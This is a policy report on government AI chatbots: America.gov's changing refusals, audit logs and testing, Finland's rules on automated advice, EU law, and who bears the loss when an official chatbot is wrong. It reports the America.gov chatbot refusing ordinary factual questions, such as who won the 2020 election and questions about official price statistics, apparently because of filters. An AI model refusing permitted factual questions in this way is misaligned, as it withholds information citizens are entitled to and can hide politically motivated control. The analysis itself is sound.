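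| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Who won in 2020? | Refused | Lotz |
| 30 September | The same, from a colleague in Arkansas | Biden | Lotz |
| 30 September | Fraud in the 2020 election | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 September | Was inflation under Biden the worst ever? | No | The Straits Times |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Who won in 2020? | Biden | Lotz |

So the chatbot did stop answering certain political questions, but neither for everyone nor for good.

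### Who changed the answers

None of this establishes who, if anyone, ordered the change. According to the headline of Weissert's article, the White House made the chatbot stop answering, and Legum writes that it "was censored". Their evidence is the change in the answers. AFP found it unclear whether the administration had altered any settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The General Services Administration did not immediately reply when Axios asked about the chatbot's restrictions.

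David Nesting, a former technology official at the federal personnel agency, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. A question about an election may be so close to the model's threshold for "too political" that whether it gets an answer depends on chance. The site uses two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, which may have different thresholds, and it stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the restrictions could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

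It seems more likely that somebody changed an instruction or a filter on the first day than that the refusals were accidental. The site stores answers, so it could repeat one accidental refusal for two hours to everyone who asked the same thing, which would look like a policy. But refusals appeared that day on the election, Trump's impeachments, his felony convictions and the price of groceries, and each subject would have needed its own accident. An engineer could have made the change to enforce the neutrality the site had advertised, with no word from the White House. The return of the answers by evening would fit equally well with an engineer loosening a filter that was too broad or with officials retreating from bad publicity.

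### One shared error or many scattered ones

Both cases depend on one system answering everyone directly. Its errors are therefore correlated, so people who ask the same question tend to get the same wrong answer. A large staff makes more scattered errors because different agents misremember different rules.

Suppose 1,000 restaurant owners ask whether they may keep some of their workers' tips. In one city, they call 50 agents, who each take 20 calls and each have a 10% chance of having the rule wrong. In another, they ask a chatbot that has the same chance of having it wrong and always gives the same answer.

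| | Fifty agents | One chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who get a wrong answer | About 100, almost always between 20 and 180 | None (90% chance) or all 1,000 (10% chance) |
| Test questions needed for a 95% chance of finding an error, if the service makes one | About 29 calls, each to a different agent | One |
| Effect of one correction | Later callers to one agent get the right answer | Everyone who asks later gets the right answer |
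| Result of asking a second time after a wrong answer | Another agent is usually right | The same wrong answer |

The agents and the chatbot each mislead 100 owners on average, but the chatbot has a small chance of a very bad result. Its errors, though, are much easier to find and fix. If nobody retrains the agents, they mislead a tenth of the people who ask throughout the year, while a faulty chatbot misleads everyone who asks until the city repairs it. Even a faulty chatbot therefore misleads fewer people over a year if the city repairs it within a tenth of that time, or about five weeks. New York's first warnings came in March 2024, and its auditors were still finding inaccurate and inconsistent answers in 2025.

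MyCity's chatbot gave different answers to the same question, so its errors were partly scattered as well. If a chatbot is wrong about tips three times in ten, a tester who asks once will probably miss the error, and would need to ask nine times for a 95% chance of seeing it. A repair may also work for "tips" but fail for "gratuities", or it may block too much, as when America.gov refused a question about official price statistics. Agents' errors are not fully independent, since a mistake in the manual misleads everyone who reads it.

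AI drafts also make agents' errors more alike. In the Los Angeles experiment, only 18.5% of answers were correct after a wrong suggestion, so a faulty draft about tips would still reach most callers. But at that rate about nine agents out of 50 would reject it, and a single report would let the office correct the draft for all 50. Accuracy rates don't capture this advantage of review before sending, which requires a button for reporting bad drafts and someone to read the reports.

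### Control over every answer

A government that can correct all of a chatbot's answers at once can use the same control to change what the chatbot tells every citizen. It can rewrite the model's instructions, add a filter, switch models, or edit the sources.

The people who approve a chatbot's source documents can change its answers without changing the chatbot itself. Retrieval-augmented generation gives citizens some protection against answers the model invents, but not against this. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent, put 37 questions to the site. She notes that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who said on launch day that AI may tell people that a vaccine does not prevent infection. If his department rewrites a page on vaccines, the chatbot's answer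 can change too, while still citing an official source correctly.

Governments have always been able to edit their websites and give helpline staff a script, and much of this control is legitimate. Voters elect governments partly to change the rules, and official answers should reflect those changes. A site for passports and pensions also doesn't need to comment on politics. But a new helpline script goes to thousands of agents, any of whom may object to it or pass it to a journalist, while a handful of people can change a chatbot's instructions. Outsiders can also archive a web page, which looks the same to everyone, whereas a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen and may differ for the next person.

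In the political cases on America.gov, refusals replaced true answers, and the omissions were easy to notice because the result of the 2020 election is widely known. A change to an answer about benefits would be harder to notice. For example, a government could instruct its chatbot to leave out a programme unless the user asks for it by name. Every answer would still be accurate, but fewer people would apply, and those who didn't would not know they had missed anything. Such a change will matter more once people can also apply through the same site.

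### Making changes visible

A public, dated log of every change to the chatbot's instructions, filters, models and sources, and who approved it, would have quickly settled the argument about America.gov. Each answer could carry a version number, so that a citizen who complains can show which version she used. If officials object that publishing the exact instructions helps people get around the safeguards, the public log could describe each change and its purpose in a sentence, while an independent auditor sees the full wording. An auditor who answers to the same officials would be a poor substitute. New York's comptroller is elected separately from the mayor, which probably made it easier for the comptroller to publish an unwelcome report.

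A public body can use logs to see what officials changed and regular tests to see what answers citizens get. It could ask its chatbot the same few hundred questions every day, in several wordings, and publish the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. It should count every question asked to avoid repeating New York's dispute over accuracy. Repeating the questions also helps to distinguish chance variation from a change of policy. If a chatbot normally refuses a question one time in ten, five or more refusals in ten attempts will happen by chance in only about one of every 600 sets of ten. The attempts have to be more than two hours apart or worded differently, because otherwise a site like America.gov may repeat a stored answer.

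Outsiders can run such tests on any chatbot that needs no login, and the reporters who compared answers from New Jersey, Florida and Arkansas did a rough version of this. A fixed set of a few hundred questions about benefits might also reveal when a chatbot leaves out a programme without saying so.

Neither logs nor tests help someone who has already acted on a wrong answer. Suppose the MyCity chatbot wrongly tells a restaurant owner in late March 2024 that he can take a cut of his workers' tips, and he starts keeping $200 a week. If the city writes to him with a correction after two weeks, he has $400 to give back, but if he finds out only when the chatbot goes offline, the sum is over $19,000, whoever has to bear the loss.

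To send someone a correction, the city needs a stored copy of the answer and an address. Storing both for everyone would discourage people from asking about debts or immigration, which is why America.gov's promise that nobody has to identify themselves is valuable. After each answer, the chatbot could instead offer to take an email address solely for corrections. For those who decline, the public body can keep a page of corrections that gives the subject, the dates and the right rule, and show a notice to anyone who asks about that subject again. Canada's tax agency did not correct callers even when its own evaluators had noticed the mistake, so a chatbot that issued corrections would be an improvement on some human services.

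## Finland: a law on when a machine may give official advice

Finnish law focuses on what an authority must do before an automated service advises anyone, whereas New York corrected its chatbot only after journalists had exposed its answers. Parliament added the main rule, section 6 a of the Act on the Provision of Digital Services, in 2023. In practice, the rule prevents generative AI from answering citizens directly, but the government now wants to allow such answers.

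Such rules are rare. While preparing the change, the Finnish government (*Suomen hallitus*) asked other EU countries whether they had national rules on automation or AI in dealings with the public. Its bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), reports that twelve, including France and Poland, had none. Only Hungary reported any, and those mainly concern how the state organises a shared chatbot. In Denmark, 26 municipalities already answer residents through Muni, a generative chatbot.

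### Six conditions for automated advice

The text of section 6 a is in Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), part of the official statute collection. It covers "service automation" (*palveluautomaatio*), a real-time exchange of messages between a user and an authority's automated system. An authority may give advice this way on six conditions:

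- The advice does not produce a decision by the authority.
- The authority has checked in advance that the content is appropriate.
- It has checked in advance that the service meets the legal standard of good language.
- It tells users that they are exchanging messages with an automated service.
- It offers them a way to contact a human being at the authority to continue.
- It offers them a way to save the conversation.

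The authority must also monitor the quality of the advice and name a person responsible for this. The section took effect on 1 May 2023, and chatbots already in use had 18 months to comply.

The advance check of content rules out generative AI, because staff can't check an answer that a model hasn't written yet. They also can't prewrite an answer for every case. If the right reply about a benefit depends on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 combinations, so an authority writes one general reply and leaves readers to work out how it applies to them.

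The section applies only to services for the public, not to tools that staff use internally. AI may therefore draft a reply freely if a customer service agent sends it, but if the reply goes out automatically, a person must have approved its content beforehand. Finnish authorities have tried generative AI as an aid for customer service staff.

An answer approved in advance may still not fit the question. The Finnish government says that Finnish chatbots sometimes misread a question or have no suitable reply.

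### Why the government wants generative AI

The Finnish Immigration Service closed its chatbot, Kamu, in October 2024 after six years because it no longer met customers' needs. A year later, the finance ministry asked 65 public organisations about their automated advice and got 15 substantive replies. Organisations valued answering at any hour and handling fewer routine questions, but they also reported heavy maintenance work and frustrated users. One organisation had given up its chatbot and another was considering it, partly because people used to generative AI saw a growing contrast between it and the chatbots.

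The government also hopes to maintain service with fewer staff. In 2024 the Tax Administration answered about 1.7 million calls and Kela, the benefits agency, about 2.2 million. If chatbots took over a fifth of these, agents would answer about 780,000 fewer calls. The government expects chatbots to take mostly the simple, short calls, so agents would save less than a fifth of their time. It also warns that authorities will have to invest first and may wait years for the savings.

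### From checking answers to checking the service

The bill would rewrite section 6 a and add a section 6 b on testing and supervision.

| | Rules since 2023 | Rules in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The authority checks the advice in advance | The authority makes sure before launch that the service will give lawful advice, then supervises it in use |
| Language | A separate advance check | Part of the general check, which includes the language laws |
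| Disclosure | The authority tells users that the service is automated | The same |
| Saved conversation | The authority offers it | The same |
| Human contact | A way to reach a person to continue the matter | Advice from a person through the authority's ordinary channels |
| Responsibility | One named person monitors quality | The authority documents who is responsible for which task |

Authorities would also have to assess how the service affects people's legal protection and whether it discriminates. The Finnish government concedes that, without prewritten answers, errors may be more common or harder to notice if authorities neglect these duties. It also recognises that one error in an automated service can reach many people. It counters that today's chatbots and advisers already make errors, but gives no error rate for the chatbots, the advisers or services without prewritten answers.

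The right to human advice would become broader but looser. It would apply to the authority's service as a whole, which protects people who cannot or will not use a chatbot, but someone whom the chatbot has failed would join the same queue as everyone else. Neither version requires a person to be available immediately, so the right is about as useful as the telephone service behind it. It would have been of little use at Canada's tax agency when only a third of calls there reached an agent.

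The government wants the new rules to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible afterwards. The 2023 rules apply until Parliament changes them. Even after that, an existing chatbot could stay under the 2023 rules unless the authority makes more than minor changes to it.

### What the consultation changed

The finance ministry received 75 responses to its draft between February and April 2026. The Tax Administration supported the draft in full because it would remove the obstacle posed by the advance check (Verohallinto, *Luonnos hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6 a §:n muuttamisesta (tekoäly neuvonnassa)*, 2026). The Finnish Centre for Pensions also supported it and pointed out that the act covers pension institutions when they advise customers automatically (Eläketurvakeskus, *Valtiovarainministeriön lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi VN/12980/2025*, 2026).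 The office of the Parliamentary Ombudsman considered rules on such advice necessary in principle, but the deputy ombudsman was among those who found some of the proposed duties too vague (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamies, 2026).

The most detailed criticism is in the University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab's *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6a §:n muuttamisesta* (2026). The researchers objected that the draft discussed chatbots but left unclear what else counted as service automation. Symptom checkers and preliminary tests, for example, can tell people whether to seek a service. More such automation could turn people away from services they are entitled to. The researchers also found no measurable quality standard in the draft, which makes it hard for an authority to know what to demand from a supplier.

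After the consultation, the government replaced "service automation" with "automatic advice", defined as advice or guidance through a real-time exchange of messages. Announcements and AI search on a website fall outside this definition unless they involve such an exchange with an individual. It still seems arguable whether the definition covers a symptom checker that asks a series of questions and ends with "you do not need an appointment". Such a tool can do more harm than a chatbot that gets opening hours wrong.

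The government also made the duties more detailed and dropped a plan to let authorities not disclose automation where it was obvious. Amnesty International's Finnish section, the Chancellor of Justice (who supervises the legality of official action) and others had insisted that authorities always tell people about automation.

TrustM's *Our Comments on Finland's Plans to Expand the Use of AI* summarises the response of a research project at Aalto University. Its recommendations concern human oversight, consultation with those affected, digital sovereignty (roughly, not depending on technology that others control) and keeping expertise within the public sector. The bill makes that expertise more important. Checking a prewritten answer requires knowing the benefit rules, but checking a generative service also requires knowing how to test it and recognising when a supplier's update has made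 it worse. An authority that replaces experienced agents with a chatbot may lose the people best able to notice when the chatbot is wrong.

Language is another concern, because Finnish authorities must often serve people in Swedish as well as Finnish, and some must serve them in Sámi languages. In a 2024 survey, people were less satisfied with chatbots and digital assistants than with any other digital service in their own language. The Legal Tech Lab criticised the removal of the separate language check. The Finnish government replies that authorities must follow the language laws anyway, but it sees a particular risk for Sámi, which has little text for training models. AI may well let authorities offer more languages, but they will have the fewest staff to check answers in the languages where the models are weakest.

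### Who answers for a chatbot's advice

The hardest question in Finland is how to apply *virkavastuu*, or official accountability, to chatbots. Section 118 of the constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone harmed by an unlawful act or omission may demand that the official be punished, and may seek compensation from the public body or the official. Advice is an official act, so an agent who gives careless advice by telephone can in principle face criminal charges, but when a chatbot answers, no official gives the advice.

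Sorri examined the problem in *Chatbot virkavastuussa?* (2022), a master's thesis at the University of Vaasa written before section 6 a existed. She found it unclear whether advice counts as an exercise of public power, which affects who is liable. The threshold for negligence is also high, so a chatbot's mistake may not make anyone criminally liable. But she thought chatbots could improve people's legal protection in one respect, because a saved conversation is evidence of what the authority told them.

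The 2023 rules avoided part of the problem because somebody had approved each prewritten answer, whereas nobody has approved a sentence that a model has just composed. The Constitutional Law Committee of Parliament has called for legislation on AI in advice, but insists that accountability must work as a real system of sanctions. The Finnish government therefore proposes to hold officials accountable for their work around the chatbot. If the law states clearly that officials must test the service, supervise it and protect users' rights, an official who neglects one of these duties may have committed an offence.

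Suppose a tax chatbot gives thousands of people the wrong filing date. If the official responsible for testing it never did so, she may well have neglected her duty. But if she tested it thoroughly, corrected the errors she found and monitored its answers, and it later failed on a question nobody had foreseen, she probably did nothing wrong, and perhaps nobody else did either. A person who missed the deadline would then have received a wrong official answer for which no individual is accountable. Whether the state compensates him is a separate question.

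That is a loss compared with the French arrangement, in which whoever sends the reply is responsible for it. Still, it would be unreasonable to hold one official responsible for every sentence. If chatbots answered 780,000 questions a year with the 90% accuracy that GOV.UK Chat reports, 78,000 answers would be inaccurate. An official can reasonably be held responsible for whether the authority measured the accuracy rate, published it and acted on it.

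The city of Turku considered the draft's model of a responsible person too strict and wanted suppliers to share responsibility for quality. Aalto University found it unclear which tasks would carry the extended liability. Both objections have merit. The bill would let private companies build and maintain a chatbot but leave the legal duties with the authority. An official could therefore face charges over a system that only the supplier understands. At a minimum, she would need access to the logs, notice of every model change and the power to switch the chatbot off. Otherwise Green's objection to naming a responsible person would apply to her too.

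### When advice becomes an automated decision

EU data protection law sets a limit that the Finnish bill cannot remove. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face decisions that software makes about them entirely on its own, for instance by profiling them, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious consequences. A country can allow such decisions by law if it adds safeguards. Finland did this for formal decisions with the Finnish government's bill *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, which also introduced section 6 a. The new bill contains no such permission for advice.

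Most advice falls outside Article 22 because it explains the rules without changing the person's legal position. EU guidelines also limit the article to serious effects. But a "decision" need not be formal. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was an automated decision, even though a bank made the final choice, because the bank almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The same reasoning might cover suggestions that staff nearly always accept, such as the Polish jobseeker profiles that counsellors changed less than 1% of the time.

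Finland's deputy data protection ombudsman considered two planned health services in which software would help professionals decide which patients to direct to care. No professional would have looked more closely at the patients the software did not select. She concluded that by not selecting these patients, the software would probably have made automated decisions about them.

The Finnish government accepts that advice can have a similar gatekeeping effect. If a chatbot wrongly discourages someone from applying for a benefit, the financial effect may be serious even though no authority has refused anything. An assessment stored during the conversation could also influence an official's later decision. Authorities would have to identify such effects before launching a chatbot, and would need a separate legal basis to use advice that falls under Article 22.

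The Legal Tech Lab doubts that the line will be easy to maintain. The government wants more personal advice, but the researchers struggle to see how a chatbot could give it without profiling, which the GDPR defines broadly as automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as health or finances. They also ask whether users will know when advice has turned into the preparation of a decision, especially if they are logged in throughout. An authority could make this clearer by asking for a login only when the user starts an application, though the chatbot could then say much less about the user's own case.

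### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act imposes two relevant kinds of duty, but only one applies to every advice chatbot of this type. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI. The Act makes an exception where this is obvious, but in light of the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, the Finnish government thinks the exception would probably never apply to official advice. The transport and communications agency, Traficom, enforces the duty in Finland.

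Human oversight is required only for high-risk systems. Before using one, public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes certain uses in education, public benefits, law enforcement and immigration, but not taxation, customs or business permits. A system in a listed area may be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt.

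Four invented examples show roughly where the two EU laws would apply.

| What the chatbot does | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Explains a tax deadline | Does not apply | Disclosure |
| Explains the general conditions for a benefit | Does not apply | Disclosure; probably not high-risk |
| Reads a man's file and tells him he does not qualify, so he never applies | May apply | Disclosure; possibly high-risk |
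| Profiles him to assess his claim to a benefit and stores the result for the official who decides | May apply | Disclosure and the high-risk duties |

The government expects most advice chatbots to fall outside the high-risk category. The Legal Tech Lab agrees but is certain that some will fall within it. Even for those, oversight requires people to supervise the system and be able to intervene, but not to read each answer before it is sent. The disclosure duty does not entitle anyone to speak to a human, and for an ordinary tax chatbot that right comes from Finnish law.

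The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of the act's duties in a package known as the digital omnibus. In April 2026 the University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab expected the high-risk duties to start in December 2027. The government prepared its bill while negotiations continued and did not expect the outcome to affect the Finnish rules. If both dates hold, Finnish authorities could launch generative chatbots eleven months before the EU's high-risk duties apply.

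The Legal Tech Lab would rather wait until suppliers have adapted their products to the EU requirements. Systems launched before those requirements apply can also avoid them unless they are changed significantly, although the original act requires high-risk systems meant for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. Waiting would achieve little for a tax chatbot, since the high-risk requirements will probably never apply to it. The case for waiting is much stronger for a chatbot that uses people's own files to tell them whether they qualify for a benefit. Finland could let authorities start with the first kind of chatbot and delay the second.

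## Who bears the loss when an official answer is wrong

A Finnish official who never tests a chatbot may face charges, but convicting her would not cover a citizen's tax bill. A woman might, for example, give her sister a flat she has let to tenants, with a taxable gain of £100,000. If she believes GOV.UK Chat's wrong answer that no capital gains tax is due and does not report the gift, HMRC, the British tax authority, may find out two years later.

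She owes £23,280 after the £3,000 annual exemption, at the 24% rate for people on higher incomes. HMRC can add a penalty of up to 30% of the tax for a mistake that was not deliberate. A 15% penalty would be £3,492, and she also owes interest.

The taxpayer owed the tax whatever anyone told her. The penalty is for carelessness, and someone who followed an official answer may not have been careless. The wrong answer may also have affected her decision about the flat, which she might otherwise have kept.

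### A discount promised by an airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused a refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

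The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, and that it made the statement negligently. Moffatt also had to have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The duty came from the commercial relationship between the company and its customer.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its representatives gave, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline also pointed to the linked page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another.

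### Why a tax office is different

The ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A government would probably come better prepared. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* terms, which also cover GOV.UK Chat, state that the app does not publish advice and that users should get professional advice before acting on its content. They exclude liability for losses, even those caused by negligence, as far as the law allows.

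A court might therefore find that the woman with the flat should not have relied on the answer. But the government promotes the chatbot as a quicker alternative to phoning, and would have to explain the purpose of the answers if people are not supposed to act on them.

A bigger difference is that a tax authority sells nothing, so the duty of care in Moffatt's case does not automatically apply to it. The remedy does not easily apply either, because Moffatt in effect got the fare the chatbot had described, which an airline is free to grant, whereas HMRC cannot create a tax exemption to match a chatbot's error. A court could in principle order the government to compensate the woman while HMRC still collected the tax, but she would first have to show that the government owed her a duty of care.

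### Britain: six tests for wrong advice

Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, British courts can hold a public authority to what it has led someone to expect. HMRC's internal manual interprets the doctrine narrowly. According to the manual, advice that is wrong in law does not bind HMRC by default (*ADML1200*), and does so only if the taxpayer passes six tests (*ADML1300*). The first three depend on how the advice was given.

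| Test | Agent on the phone | Agent who sends an AI draft | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| She made plain that she wanted fully considered advice, and for what purpose | She can say so, and the agent can confirm it | She can say so in her letter | She can type it, but no person reads it first |
| She gave all the relevant information | The agent can ask about tenants | The agent can ask, if they notice that the draft does not | The chatbot would have to ask |
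| HMRC's advice was clear and unqualified | Possibly, but she has to prove what the agent said | Yes, if the letter contains no caveat | The answer was clear, but the terms told her to check it |

She must also have acted on the advice, be worse off as a result, and show that applying the correct law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. An agent who reviews drafts improves her chances mainly by asking about tenants, but a good agent who asked would have given her the right answer anyway.

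HMRC could also argue that it never advised her, because the Government Digital Service runs the chatbot. This part of the manual also covers only specific advice to individual taxpayers. The chatbot's answer looks specific because it responds to her question, but the system writes it from general guidance.

HMRC's public statement sounds a little more generous than its manual, though the factors HMRC considers are much the same. As ICAEW's *When can you rely on HMRC guidance?* (2023) summarises the statement, HMRC may be bound if the taxpayer could reasonably expect this and would otherwise suffer serious detriment. The manual adds, in HMRC's *ADML1605*, that wrong advice binds HMRC "only in exceptional circumstances".

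### A caravan, a jewellery seller and some dip pots

Advice from a human agent often gives no better protection. A man named Sewell phoned HMRC before building a static caravan on his land, and an adviser told him the work would qualify for a zero rate of VAT. HMRC later refused his refund claim of over £16,000. The tribunal sympathised but struck out his appeal because it had no power to decide whether HMRC should honour the advice, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No FTT jurisdiction for incorrect HMRC advice* (2024). The tribunal added that he would have lost anyway, because he admitted he would have built the caravan even with the right advice. The woman with the flat would face the same question about her gift.

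The judge remarked that HMRC often criticises taxpayers for not checking their position with it, and suggested it consider whether that was fair if this was typical of its advice.

A month later a jewellery business won a similar argument. HMRC had told it, in an unsolicited message, to wait for its VAT registration before charging customers VAT, then demanded VAT for the waiting period. Manzini, in *Specific advice overrides guidelines*, reports that the tribunal cancelled the assessment. HMRC's published guidance explained the rule correctly, but the tribunal reasoned that a specific message to a taxpayer overrides general guidance.

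This would help the woman with the flat if a court treated the chatbot's answer as a specific message, because the correct guidance behind the link would then matter less. The jewellery business had not asked for any advice, let alone fully considered advice, so it would have failed the first of HMRC's six tests. These tests are HMRC's own reading of the law, and a tribunal may take a broader view.

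But the victory now looks fragile. In *Queenscourt Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC*, decided in May 2026, HMRC had repaid a KFC franchisee's VAT on dip pots and then wanted the money back. The Upper Tribunal doubted that the lower tribunal could hear arguments about legitimate expectation in such appeals, and criticised an earlier decision that had allowed them. It left the question open because the company won on the VAT rules. According to Solicitors Journal's *Queenscourt v HMRC*, the Upper Tribunal also agreed that HMRC's change of mind was not unfair enough for the legitimate expectation argument to succeed.

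If the tax tribunal cannot help, the remaining steps are a complaint to HMRC, an appeal to the Adjudicator, who reviews such complaints independently, and judicial review in the High Court. Needham (2025), in *When HMRC Gives Wrong Advice*, calls judicial review "ruinously costly". Appealing to the Adjudicator is free, but the redress is small. In 2024–25, the Adjudicator's Office (2025) upheld 287 complaints against HMRC in full or in part and recommended redress of £55,398, an average of £193. The total included £17,649 in liabilities that HMRC was to give up, less than the woman's tax bill alone. Many of these complaints concerned delays or poor handling rather than wrong advice, and HMRC may have settled the strongest cases earlier.

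HMRC used to be more lenient. Under a VAT concession that it withdrew in 2009, a business misled by an officer who knew all the facts had to pay the correct tax only from the date someone pointed out the error. Needham notes that officials did not always apply the concession generously.

Penalties are easier to escape. Sandra Krywald, a trader, delayed three VAT returns after HMRC wrongly told her she needed opening balances. Manzini reports that the tribunal reduced her penalties to zero because she had taken reasonable care and so had a reasonable excuse. The woman with the flat could make a similar argument about her £3,492, whether the wrong answer came from an agent or the chatbot, though HMRC might reply that a careful person would have opened the link.

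### The United States and Canada

American law is at least as strict about money that Congress has not authorised. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office gave him an outdated rule, so he worked overtime and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids paying money from the Treasury without authority from Congress, whatever an official has said.

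Under section 6404(f) of the US tax code, the IRS must cancel a penalty that results from wrong written advice by one of its officers or employees, if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing, gave accurate information and reasonably relied on the advice. Review before sending could therefore change the legal result. An AI draft that an IRS employee approves and sends is presumably written advice from an employee. The same words from a chatbot probably are not, even though the taxpayer has as much reason to believe them.

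The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to official procedures, considered the problem with the help of a report by Blank and Osofsky. Its *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) observes that agencies generally maintain that people cannot rely on automated guidance. Yet a tool that asks for personal facts encourages people to rely on it, because they may assume its answer takes all those facts into account.

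ACUS recommends that agencies consider when good-faith reliance on a tool should protect someone from a penalty, and tell users prominently what they decide. It does not propose making the answers binding, but it says an agency that reserves the right to depart from an answer should also state this in the user's written record. Agencies do not have to follow these recommendations, and an agency could follow them by clearly announcing that it offers no protection.

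In the conclusion of their book on automated guidance, Blank and Osofsky (2025) describe a trade-off between stating the law accurately and making it easy to understand. Those who benefit most from easily understood guidance are often people who cannot afford an adviser. They also bear the most risk if the guidance is wrong, because they lack the protections of a taxpayer with an adviser, who can often use the adviser's opinion as a defence against penalties and may be able to sue if the adviser was negligent.

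Canada's Income Tax Act allows the tax agency to cancel penalties and interest going back up to ten years, and the agency's guidelines list wrong information from the agency as one of the grounds. The relief is discretionary, so the taxpayer has to apply and persuade an official. The tax itself remains due unless the cabinet forgives it through a remission order, which can be granted because of wrong official advice. Someone misled by the agency's chatbot would have to explain why they relied on a service that warned them to use it at their own risk.

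### What a signature secures

Defenders of review argue that a human signature secures accountability. Being accountable can mean being identifiable, having to explain the answer, being open to punishment, or compensating the citizen, and a signature secures these to different degrees.

| | Agent alone | Agent who sends an AI draft | GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is identifiable? | The agent | The agent | The official in charge of the system |
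| Who can explain the answer? | The agent | The agent can explain the approval, but perhaps not the draft | The team can explain the design and show the sources |
| Who is open to punishment? | The agent | The agent, even if the software made the mistake | Nobody for a single answer, perhaps an official for poor testing |
| Who compensates the citizen? | The public body, rarely | The public body, rarely | The public body, if a court disregards the terms |

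A signature helps most by identifying a responsible official, but a chatbot can have a named official too. The Government Digital Service's transparency record lists its Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner of GOV.UK Chat. The director is less closely tied to any one of the system's thousands of answers than an agent is to a letter they signed, but has far more power to correct what went wrong.

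An agent's signature helps least with compensation. Public bodies do not normally make agents pay a citizen's tax, and an agent could hardly afford to. If HMRC disciplined the agent who had approved the wrong letter about the flat, the woman would still owe £23,280. The risk of discipline may make agents read more carefully, but this protects later citizens only if agents have the time and knowledge to find the errors.

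Where they don't, the signature can do harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot suddenly handed control to pilots whose long reliance on automation had left them badly prepared.

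An agent who must approve a draft every two minutes could end up in the same position. Suppose the drafting tool wrongly states that gifts to sisters are exempt, and 50 agents each receive such a draft. If they resisted wrong suggestions as often as the advisers in Los Angeles did, about nine would correct the error and 41 would send it. If one of the 41 citizens complains, investigators will find one wrong letter with one agent's name on it. Disciplining that agent would leave the tool unchanged and treat as carelessness a mistake that most of their colleagues also made.

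But Elish's idea does not excuse every agent. An agent who had half an hour, the manual open and a supervisor to ask, but approved the letter without reading it, deserves the blame. An investigator can tell whether an agent was in that position by looking at the workload and at how many other agents approved the same draft.

When AI answers go straight to citizens, the citizen is the person closest to the error. GOV.UK Chat's terms make her responsible for checking the answer, and the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group reminds users that they remain responsible for complying with the tax rules. She has less control over the system than any agent and knows less about tax. Removing the agent therefore makes the citizen the crumple zone, the person blamed for the system's error, and she also has to pay the resulting bill.

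### Proving what the answer was

Even to escape just the penalty, the woman has to show what she asked and what answer she got. Moffatt's case shows how much the form of the record matters. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking, and an employee quoted a fare of about $380. The tribunal had no evidence of whether they discussed applying after the journey, but a screenshot showed what the chatbot had said about it.

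The only record of a phone call to a public body may be the agent's short note or a recording that the caller does not hold. LITRG's *Finding tax information on GOV.UK* advises people to write down the date, time and adviser's name so that someone can find the recording. A full recording can be better evidence than a letter because it also shows which facts the caller gave.

A citizen who receives a letter drafted by AI has a permanent copy of the answer and doesn't need other records to prove what it said. The agency may also hold an edit log, with the draft, the changes and the time the employee spent on the letter. The employee may badly need this log, since it can show that a false sentence came from the software, or that a supervisor's target left 40 seconds for each letter. An agency that deletes its drafts therefore removes evidence that could protect its staff.

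A chat transcript contains the exact question and answer, but the user can easily lose it. According to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), clearing old messages before asking about something new makes the answers more accurate, but the user can no longer see the earlier ones. The Government Digital Service keeps cleared conversations on its servers for 12 months before deleting them, according to its October 2025 privacy notice for test users. Users can request a copy of their personal data while it exists.

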